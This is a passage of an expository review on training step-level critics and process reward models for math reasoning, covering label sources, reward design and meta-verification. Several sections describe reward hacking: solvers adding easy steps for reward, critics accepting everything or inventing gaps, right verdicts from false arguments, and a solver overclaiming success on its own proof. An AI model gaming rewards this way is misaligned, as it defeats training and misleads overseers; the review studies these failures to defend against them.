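Reinforcement learning can also use step scores. A *dense* reward gives separate feedback along the way instead of one reward for the final answer, so training can reinforce steps 0 and 1 of the divisibility example and discourage step 2. The training algorithm needs numerical scores for a huge number of attempts, which favours a scorer that uses little compute.

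Solvers can learn to exploit a model that scores steps, a problem known as *reward hacking*. For instance, if each correct step earns a reward, a solver can collect more by adding easy steps that don't help solve the problem. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports that interest in step rewards declined after DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose developers had success with rewards for final answers. R1's developers had also said that reasoning is difficult to divide into steps.

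He and colleagues tried to fix both problems by prompting a reasoning model to judge the steps, then merging neighbouring steps with the same verdict and giving each merged block one reward. Ten correct steps in a row therefore earn no more than a single correct step, and the exact division into steps matters less. After training on 1,070 problems, a 7-billion-parameter solver improved by 6.67 points on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to two of its 30 problems. The reward did not directly use the explanations, so a critic that writes them is worth using here only if doing so improves its verdicts.

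### Repairing a solution

An explanation can help more directly when a solver has to correct its work. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) compares critiques of each step with general feedback. In the step-level method, Verbal Process Supervision, a critic labels every step as correct, partly correct or incorrect and describes what to change. The solver then rewrites the solution, keeping the sound steps, for up to four rounds. In the other method, the same critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three sentences of advice without mentioning any step.

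Chen used models from the GPT-5.4 family, with the critic set to reason for longer than the solver:

| Test | Solver alone | Most common of five answers | General complaint | Step-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 92.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| AIME 2025 (30 mathematics problems) | 26.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | not reported | 41.7% | 37.9% | 50.0% |

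Step-level critiques did better than general complaints by 8.5 to 12.1 points. On the science questions, the solver did worse with a general complaint than with no feedback.

One of the mathematics problems suggests why. The solver had a sound method but counted one case twice in its last step. Given the general complaint, with its advice to recheck the cases and try another way of counting, the solver abandoned the method and made a new mistake. The step-level critique confirmed steps 1 to 4, identified the case that step 5 had counted twice, and gave the correction (subtract 1). The solver changed only that step and got the right answer.

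The step-level critic also read the full solution and could supply the correction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of locating the error. Earlier work by Yang, Bai and colleagues suggests the correction matters a great deal, since restarting just before the error barely helped their solver. Chen also ran each test only once and reported the best round for the step-level method. The 10-point difference on the AIME amounts to three problems.

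The apparent rise from 26.7% to 90.0% on the AIME is even less reliable. If a solver is right 26.7% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right averages no more than about 79%. Yet a simple vote among five attempts scored 88.9%, which suggests that the 26.7% figure for the solver alone is too low.

Step-level critiques also lowered accuracy in some cases. Chen reports the solver's unaided accuracy for 11 combinations of models and tests, and in six of them the solver was less accurate even after the best round of critiques. On the science questions, critiques from GLM-5.1 reduced the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Super from 79.2% to 61.1% at best, although GLM-5.1 was the stronger model when each worked alone. Anyone who uses a critic to repair solutions should therefore keep the original and check that the new version is better.

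## Obtaining the labels a critic learns from

A general-purpose model can work as a critic with only a prompt, but training a critic or a scorer takes thousands of solutions with the first error labeled. Developers get these labels from people, final answers, Lean or other models. The source determines how many labels they can collect and what mistakes the labels contain, and a critic may learn those mistakes.

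### Human labels

The main public collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues used to train their PRM. It contains about 800,000 labels on short solutions to 12,000 competition problems, with about 11 labels per solution. The researchers left out nearly 300,000 more labels, which were quality checks or came from tasks that labellers couldn't complete.

Before starting, each labeller had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because a solution might have biased them towards one method. They could mark a doubtful step as neutral, for example if it was valid but misleading. Yang and colleagues later counted neutral steps as correct when they trained DeepCritic.

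Because human labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions for labelling that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under their current PRM. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. As a result of this selection, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer, so the dataset has relatively few solutions that reach a right answer despite a wrong step.

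Human labels transfer to harder problems better than this narrow source might suggest. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter scorer on labels from different sources and compared F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of labels | Training examples | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Hardest olympiad set (Omni-MATH) | Average of all four sets |
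|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 60.9% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2% | 44.3% | 56.5% |

The rollout and judge labels were for the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. The human labels were for other solutions, so comparing them with the other two is less exact.

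### Rollout labels

For a rollout label, a solver continues *K* times from the end of step *t*, and a program compares each final answer aₖ with the right answer a*. The label is the share of continuations that succeed:

ŷₜ = (1/K) · Σₖ 1[aₖ = a*]

Here 1[aₖ = a*] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. This is a *soft* label. A *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none do.

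Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule for DeepCritic. In a solution with a wrong final answer, the first error is the step from which every continuation fails, as long as:

- every continuation from each later step also fails, and
- more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeed.

They discarded solutions with no such step. They labelled a solution with a correct final answer as error-free only if more than half of the continuations from each step succeeded.

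For example, the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 60 divisible by 4 or 6 has the answer 20. The first error in the solution is step 2, which assumes that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. Suppose three different solvers each write eight continuations per step. The table gives invented counts of how many reach 20.

| Step | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
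|---|---|---|---|
| 0: There are 15 multiples of 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1: There are 10 multiples of 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 2: We have counted only 24 and 48 twice (wrong) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3: The total is 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: The answer is 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **First error under DeepCritic's rule** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

Only solver A gives the right label. Solver B often corrects the count, since 12 is divisible by both numbers, so the wrong step is marked correct and the error label falls one step late. Solver C can finish the problem from step 0 by listing the numbers, but after step 1 it always subtracts the overlap and makes the mistake about 24 itself, so a correct step is marked wrong.

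If solver B had recovered in only three continuations, DeepCritic's rule would have discarded the solution, but step 2 would still have received a hard label of "correct".

Zhang and colleagues point out that rollouts estimate a solver's chance of reaching the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. Both failures arise from this difference.

Sampling only eight continuations per step adds further errors by chance. If a solver succeeds 20% of the time after a sound step, all eight continuations fail about 17% of the time, and the hard label marks the step as incorrect. If the solver recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one of the eight succeeds about 34% of the time, and the step is labeled correct.

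*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for these labeling errors by comparing rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the mistake too early were mostly on problems the solver rarely got right. For a strong solver, labels that placed the mistake too late were mostly on problems it usually got right. On those easier problems, the rollouts usually placed the mistake near the right step, but tended to place it late.

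A step from which only one or two continuations succeed is hard to label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such successes are often incidental, for example because the solver later corrects itself, and that counting these steps as correct harms training. Yet Zhang and colleagues got better results by counting a step as correct after a single success than with any higher threshold they tried. A higher threshold catches more wrong steps but also rejects more sound ones from which the solver rarely succeeds. DeepCritic's rule discards the doubtful cases instead, which leaves less training data.

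Rollouts save human time but use a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. Ding and colleagues cut the computation to about 6% of the usual amount by using a small solver and running rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. They also adjusted some of the labels for the solver's ability by dividing the success rate after a step by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If a solver gets a problem right half the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

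### Filtering rollout labels with another model

A second model can remove some of the bad labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a judge model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure. In the example, solver B's five successes after step 2 would all count as failures, and the label would move to the right step.

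With solvers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, unfiltered hard labels matched human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest solver did no better than the smallest. Filtering the labels with a 14-billion-parameter judge raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. Filtering can't help with sound steps that the solver fails to continue from, because the solver can fail later whether or not the earlier step was sound. For these, the researchers trained a scorer, replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores, and trained again. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4% with unfiltered labels to 44.3% with the judge, and to 57.4% with both the judge and relabelling.

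Zhang and colleagues had a judge model label the steps independently and kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on which step contained the first error. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A scorer trained on this smaller set did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same filter on a larger scale to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The discarded solutions probably include many of the subtle errors that a critic most needs to see, since the two methods are most likely to disagree on those.

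Carefully selected rollout labels can also train a critic that writes explanations. Yang and colleagues raised DeepCritic's score from 54.1% to 63.5% with 14,200 automatically labelled solutions. It reached 67.1% with 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, but that set was almost three times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much better each human label is.

### What a final answer can certify

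Rollout labels are one kind of *outcome-verified label*, a label derived from something a machine can check. The simplest outcome-verified labels mark a whole solution as right or wrong by its final answer. These labels don't locate errors or show that the steps are sound.

Lightman and colleagues compared three kinds of labels by training small models on identical sets of solutions. Models trained on step labels from their large PRM chose better solutions than models trained on its labels for whole solutions. Models trained on labels based on final answers did worst, probably because those labels reward right answers that come from bad reasoning.

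Rollout labels have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers built from the same base model on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On average across the four sets, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located 3.8% of the errors, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K and 53.9% for the one trained on filtered labels.

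Final answers can also help select critiques. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, produced some of their flawed solutions by having a model insert a mistake into a correct one, so they knew where the error was. They gave GPT-4o this information and had it write a critique. A solver then revised the solution ten times using the critique, and they kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions reached the right answer.

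This produced 76,321 critiques, and crowdworkers judged 1.2% of those sampled to be of low quality. The test favours useful critiques, but one with a faulty explanation can still pass if it leads the solver to the right answer. Inserted mistakes may also differ from those that models make on their own.

None of these methods works for proofs, because any continuation can end with the statement to be proved whether or not the argument is valid.

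### Labels from Lean

LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, uses Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. The procedure starts from about 17,800 theorems that already have formal statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, since it might otherwise repair or abandon the flawed attempts that the researchers want to collect.
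2. Lean checks the formal lines in order and reports the first failure. If there is none, a second model checks that the sentences and the formal lines express the same mathematics.
3. If a line fails, the second model reads Lean's message and decides whether the mathematics or only the formal code is at fault. It may try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics.
4. Steps before the first mathematical error count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as wrong. The critic trains only on the sentences and their labels, and never sees the Lean code.

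One theorem is that for every exponent *k* ≥ 2 and every bound *N*, some number *n* greater than *N* divides the sum of the *k*-th powers of its divisors. The attempted proof uses *n* = 1, which isn't greater than every *N*. Lean rejects the line asserting that 1 is greater than *N*, and the label marks a real error.

Another proof shows that if *d* divides *n*, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. It correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but the Lean line cites this fact in a form that the library doesn't accept. Lean therefore rejects a correct step, and a critic trained on this label would learn to mark that step as wrong.

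To find out how common such cases were, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample of 100 proofs without seeing the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that LeanPRM labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit covered 30 flagged steps from each of several error classes. In each of the four classes that describe problems with the formal code, the judge considered 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these classes. That left 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, with 152,005 step labels produced without human annotation.

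Many doubtful labels remain. The audit also covered the two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, which together account for roughly half of the remaining incorrect proofs. In each class, the judge considered 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that most of these steps are correct but failed in Lean for formal reasons and were misclassified by the second model.

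With only 30 steps per class, the true share of sound steps could plausibly be from about 27% to 61%, and the judge may also have made mistakes. Still, the audits suggest that LeanPRM's labels are much more reliable for correct proofs than for errors. A complete formal proof is strong evidence that an argument works, but Lean may reject a line only because the model wrote bad code.

### Comparing Lean labels with human labels

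Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and on PRM800K, with the same method and the same number of updates:

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step label right) | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify (whole solutions) | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench (whole proofs) | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| PRMBench (first error) | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
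| ProcessBench (F1) | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% |

The figures for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench average the accuracy on correct work and the accuracy on incorrect work. IMO-GradingBench is a set of human-graded olympiad proofs. Training the same model to solve problems instead of checking them left its LeanPRM-Bench score at 48.3%, so extra mathematical training doesn't explain the gains.

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs produced by the same procedure as the training data, which gives the LeanPRM model an advantage there. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the training carries over to other proofs. The model trained on PRM800K was too lenient on IMO-GradingBench, accepting about 79% of the proofs when only about 30% were fully correct.

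Training on LeanPRM barely changed the ProcessBench score, while training on PRM800K raised it by almost nine points. One likely reason is that ProcessBench has short solutions like those in PRM800K. Another is that LeanPRM's rule on justification gaps is stricter than ProcessBench's, so a model trained on LeanPRM should flag errors too early in some ProcessBench solutions. Hard2Verify's rule on these gaps is closer to LeanPRM's.

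Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a longer training run, where the number of flags before the labelled step rose from 158 to 379. However, the training data also changed during that run, and they did not check whether the early flags marked real gaps. Sound steps mislabelled as unsound in LeanPRM could also teach a model to flag too early.

LeanPRM contains proofs and PRM800K contains solutions with final answers, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean labels are better than human ones in general. The kind of text may matter as much as the labels. To separate these effects, someone would have to label the same proofs in different ways and train a critic on each set. For now, the results suggest choosing training data that resembles the work the critic will check and uses the same definition of an error.

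### Labels without a known answer

Developers can also label steps without final answers or formal proofs by having a model check each solution many times. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) generated eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times. They labeled each step with the majority judgment, then used one check that matched the majority on every step as a training example.

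The scorer trained on these labels reached 67.5% on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9% for one trained on labels from a single check of each solution. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The model's majority label matched theirs on 89% of the steps, and the label from a single check matched on 76%.

Giving the checking model the right final answer produced a slightly lower score than majority voting, 66.4%. Rahman and colleagues explain that the model tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. The gap is small, but it suggests that giving a checker the answer can bias it as well as inform it.

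Checking a ten-step solution sixteen times takes fewer runs than 80 rollouts, although the total compute depends on the size of the models and the length of each run. Because the method needs no final answer, it could in principle label proofs, but Rahman and colleagues tested it only on problems with final answers. Voting removes the model's occasional mistakes, but if the model accepts the same false step in most of its checks, the majority label will be wrong, and a critic trained on it will learn to miss that error.

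## Training a critic with reinforcement learning

A step label shows where an error is but not why it is wrong. Developers therefore usually train a critic in two stages. They first fine-tune a model on a few thousand written critiques to teach it to examine a solution step by step. Then they use reinforcement learning to improve the model's own critiques. The second stage needs only labels, but what the critic learns depends on what the reward measures.

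### Writing the first critiques

DeepCritic, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2025, is a clear example of this recipe. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model whose critiques mostly repeated each step and then approved it. To produce better examples, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, criticize solutions from PRM800K in three passes:

1. **First critique.** The model sees the whole solution but criticizes only one step. When asked about all the steps at once, it tended to write very brief comments.
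2. **Critique of the critique.** The model checks the same step by another method, or looks for flaws in the first critique. It does this 16 times, and the researchers randomly choose one attempt whose judgment matches the human label.
3. **Merging.** The model combines the two critiques into one text that reads as if it had made a judgment and then reconsidered it.

The researchers kept a solution only if the second-pass judgments matched the human labels on every step, which left about 4,500 long critiques. In these, the first pass had misjudged 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (about 14%) and 738 of 23,706 correct ones (about 3%). The corrected cases are useful because they give the model examples of revising a wrong judgment.

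The selection compares only judgments, so a bad argument for the right judgment can still get through. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, took a different approach when they trained Scout, a model that finds mistakes in the work of AI agents. They gave the correct labels to the model that wrote the example analyses and had it retry until its verdicts matched. They argue that this keeps the reasoning accurate. But if a label is wrong, the model has to produce a justification for it, which would be a problem with labels as noisy as some of those from rollouts or Lean.

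### Comparing critiques of the same solution

For the second stage, Yang and colleagues used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same solution, eight in this case. Each critique *i* receives a reward rᵢ, which is 1 if it returns the right step number (or −1 for a correct solution) and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each critique:

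Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of the eight critiques find the right step, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right critique has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one critique is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that solution.

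Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, which helps keep training stable.

In this standard form, every word of a critique gets the same advantage, so if a critique reaches the right step number through a false argument, training reinforces that argument too.

### What each stage added

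Yang and colleagues report average F1 scores over six test sets: the four parts of ProcessBench, one set from PRM800K, and one from a collection of school arithmetic problems. The table also gives the average for ProcessBench alone, calculated from their results.

| Critic | ProcessBench | All six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| After fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques | 52.4% | 54.1% |
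| After reinforcement learning with automatic labels | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with human labels | 66.3% | 67.1% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain. The 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the fine-tuning examples scored 54.6% on the six sets. Fine-tuning brought the 7-billion-parameter critic almost to that level, and reinforcement learning then raised its score well above 54.6%.

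However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, scored 63.4% without any training as a critic. When each model took a majority vote over eight critiques, DeepCritic led by only 70.5% to 69.9%. Much of what DeepCritic learned from its training may therefore be careful general reasoning rather than a skill specific to criticism.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques helped a much larger solver. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 77.0% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. Revising the solutions that DeepCritic rejected raised its accuracy to 82.0%. The revisions turned 7.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 2.0% from right to wrong. With the untrained 7B model as the critic, accuracy fell slightly to 76.2%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, DeepCritic's critiques raised accuracy from 11.7% to 15.0%, or two more problems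 out of 60.

Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but a critic can also help by giving away the answer. The researchers reported DeepSeek's model separately because it often went on to solve the problem in its critique. One of the DeepCritic critiques they print, about the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, also gives the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from the critic's own problem-solving.

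### Rewards that a critic can exploit

A critic rewarded only for judging whether a proof contains an error can earn much of the reward by accepting every proof if most are correct. Plain accuracy has the same weakness. DeepCritic's reward is harder to exploit because the critic has to identify the erroneous step in a flawed solution, but a critic that always returns −1 (no error) still earns the full reward on every correct solution.

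Labels for every step allow a more detailed reward, but Rahman, Kim and colleagues point out problems with the two obvious choices. One is to reward the critic only when all its labels are right, but the reward is then zero so often that the critic learns very little. The other is to average two *recalls*, the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct (R_c) and the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong (R_i). A critic that labels every step correct then scores 0.5 on a flawed solution, and this shortcut is hard to improve on because most steps are correct.

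Their solution was to multiply the recalls, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same reward for LeanPRM a month later:

r = 0.7 · R_step + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict on the whole proof is correct, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, R_step = R_c · R_i. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 if the critic labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the example of a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are wrong. A critic that flags only step 6 labels all four sound steps correctly and catches half of the wrong ones. Its reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The table compares this with other possible answers:

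| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Average of the two | Product | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Step 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Steps 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Steps 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving every step the same label makes the product zero. A critic that accepts everything still earns the full reward on correct proofs, but this doesn't help it on flawed ones, because GRPO compares critiques only within the same proof. If a proof's first step is wrong, though, LeanPRM's rule makes every later step wrong too, so flagging all the steps is correct and earns the full reward.

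The verdict term helps early in training, when the critic may not catch any real errors. The product is then zero for every critique in the group, so without the verdict term the critic would have nothing to learn from. LeanPRM also gives no reward if the verdict contradicts the step labels, for example when the critic rejects a proof without flagging a step.

The formula penalizes some misplaced flags more than others. In a twelve-step proof with an error in step 3, steps 3 to 12 all count as wrong. A critic that starts flagging at step 4 catches nine of the ten wrong steps and earns 0.93. One that starts at step 2 mislabels one of only two sound steps and earns 0.65. DeepCritic's reward would be zero in both cases. LeanPRM's reward gives a critic more to learn from early in training, but DeepCritic's is closer to the task of finding the exact step.

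After 500 updates with this reward, a model with 0.6 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 54.0% of LeanPRM-Bench proofs, up from 22.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 45.7% to 75.0%, about level with the 4-billion-parameter model. When the 4-billion-parameter critic had to choose among 16 attempts at proving an olympiad problem, it did only slightly better than chance, picking a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

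### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

The rewards described so far don't depend on whether the explanation is true. The earlier problem about four consecutive even integers, which Yang and colleagues chose to demonstrate what DeepCritic had learned, shows why this matters. The critique left out the condition that the smallest integer, *x*, is even, and so rejected a true claim when the step needed, at most, more justification.

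The missing condition also changes the answer. The critique's expression for the sum, (2*k*)², and its result, *x* = *k*² − 3, are correct. Without the condition, the smallest *k* that makes *x* positive is 2, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. But *x* is even only if *k* is odd, so *k* must be 3 and the correct answer is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. A critique like this would still receive the full reward in training, because it identifies the labelled step.

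The critique of the 2⁸ problem has a similar weakness. Step 3 of the solution contains the false rule that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². The rule fails for *n* = 0, since 1 × 2 = 2 but 2² leaves a remainder of 4. The critique labels the pattern correct and places the first error in step 4. Step 4 gives the remainder of 2⁵ first as 3 and then as 2, but the critique also misses this contradiction and marks only the value for 2⁸ as wrong.

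Such explanations are still common in much stronger models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' critiques of 888 model-written proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral exams. Another model compared the critiques with experts' analyses of the proofs, and its assessments agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it gave a correct and complete explanation for only 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 70.6% and 55.8%, so the share was about a fifth.

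### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

One remedy is *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the errors named in a critique are real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made it part of the reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their critic reads a whole proof and lists the problems it finds, but doesn't return a step number. It also gives the proof a score *s′*: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

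They trained the critic in stages:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to give a sample of the proofs a score *s*.
2. They trained a first critic with the reward R_format · R_score. R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise, and R_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.
3. Experts then read this critic's analyses and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems were real and justified the score.
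4. They used these expert scores to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge analyses in the same way.
5. They continued training the critic with the meta-verifier's score, R_meta, as an extra factor:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

Under the first reward, a critic can earn the full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 and inventing a gap. With the extra factor, the critic earns nothing if the meta-verifier rejects the invented gap. A sound analysis with the wrong score also loses reward. For example, giving 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns at most 0.5.

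On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Critiques can therefore improve without any change in verdict accuracy, the usual measure. The same meta-verifier supplied both the quality figures and the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, and scores from experts would be better evidence of improvement.

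Kong and colleagues used a variant in which the meta-verifier compares each critique with an expert's analysis of the proof. This is an easier task than judging the critique unaided, but it requires an expert analysis for every training proof, and they used about 2,000. They trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for the explanation, then tested only its verdicts:

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
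|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the explanation as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |

Here, rewarding the explanation also seems to have improved the verdicts. But the test had only 94 proofs, so if about half were flawed, the difference in rejections is two or three proofs.

Adding correct proofs to the training data had a larger effect. Most of the difficult proofs that the experts had analysed were flawed, and after training on more of them, the critic accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Kong and colleagues then had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired versions as correct examples. With these examples, the critic accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and still rejected 77.0% of flawed ones. Even with a better reward, a critic still needs to train on a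 reasonable balance of correct and flawed work.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification outside mathematics, to a model that checks images. A second model judges whether the faults described in a rejection are really there.

### Rewarding a successful repair

Another way to test a critique is to see whether it leads to a correct solution. Tang and colleagues used this test to select training examples for SCRIT. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution and asked it to criticize another solution step by step and then correct it. The same model then checked the corrected solution, and they kept the critique only if the model found no errors.

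The check removed critiques that approved every step but then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. About 51% of the 665,000 critiques passed. After fine-tuning on 170,000 examples, the model's average F1 score rose from 37.8% to 45.0% on tests that required it to locate and correct errors. This training was supervised, but the same check could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

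Selecting critiques by whether they lead to a successful repair favours easy problems. The pass rate was 91.8% for school arithmetic but 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the critic learned from relatively few of the difficult cases where people most need help.

A reward for repairs also has to discourage harmful changes, such as the 2.0% of answers that went from right to wrong after DeepCritic's critiques. *ReCrit* (2026), which covers scientific reasoning, distinguishes four outcomes:

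| Before the critique | After the critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | strongly positive |
| Right | Right | weakly positive |
| Wrong | Wrong | weakly negative |
| Right | Wrong | strongly negative |

The penalty for a solution that stays wrong is small because the problem may be too hard. A large penalty could teach the model to change its answers blindly.

Repair-based rewards have two weaknesses. The reward partly measures the solver, because a good solver can recover despite a bad critique and a weak one can fail despite a good critique. A critic can also earn the reward by stating the final answer without finding the error. Proofs have no final answer to state, but someone still has to judge whether the repaired proof is valid, which is the kind of judgment the critic is being trained to make.

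### Training the solver and the critic together

A fixed critic becomes less useful as the solver improves, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the solver. They trained the critic first, then initialized the solver from a copy of it and used the critic's scores as the solver's reward. They then used the solver's new proofs to train the next critic.

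They noticed that when the solver judged its own proof, it tended to claim success even when the separate critic easily found flaws. So they required it to write a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, and rewarded both:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_analysis)

R_proof is the critic's score for the proof. R_analysis multiplies the accuracy of the solver's own score by the meta-verifier's score for its analysis. The table shows the reward in some typical cases:

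| Critic's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Quality of its analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

A solver that can't prove the theorem earns more reward by reporting that it failed. The best strategy is to find and fix as many errors in the proof as possible before finishing.

In the last two rounds of training, models also replaced the experts who had labelled the new proofs. The critic analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

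Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every analysis misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct, and the next critic learns to accept it. The solver could then learn to produce proofs with that kind of error, so experts still need to check samples of the results. They did so for the final system, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

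Joint training is safer for code, because running a program gives a result that neither model can influence. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the programs the solver is currently writing. The critic learns to predict whether a program passes, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a failed test. The type of failure is less informative than a full explanation, but a machine can check it.

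### Training a solver with a calibrated judge

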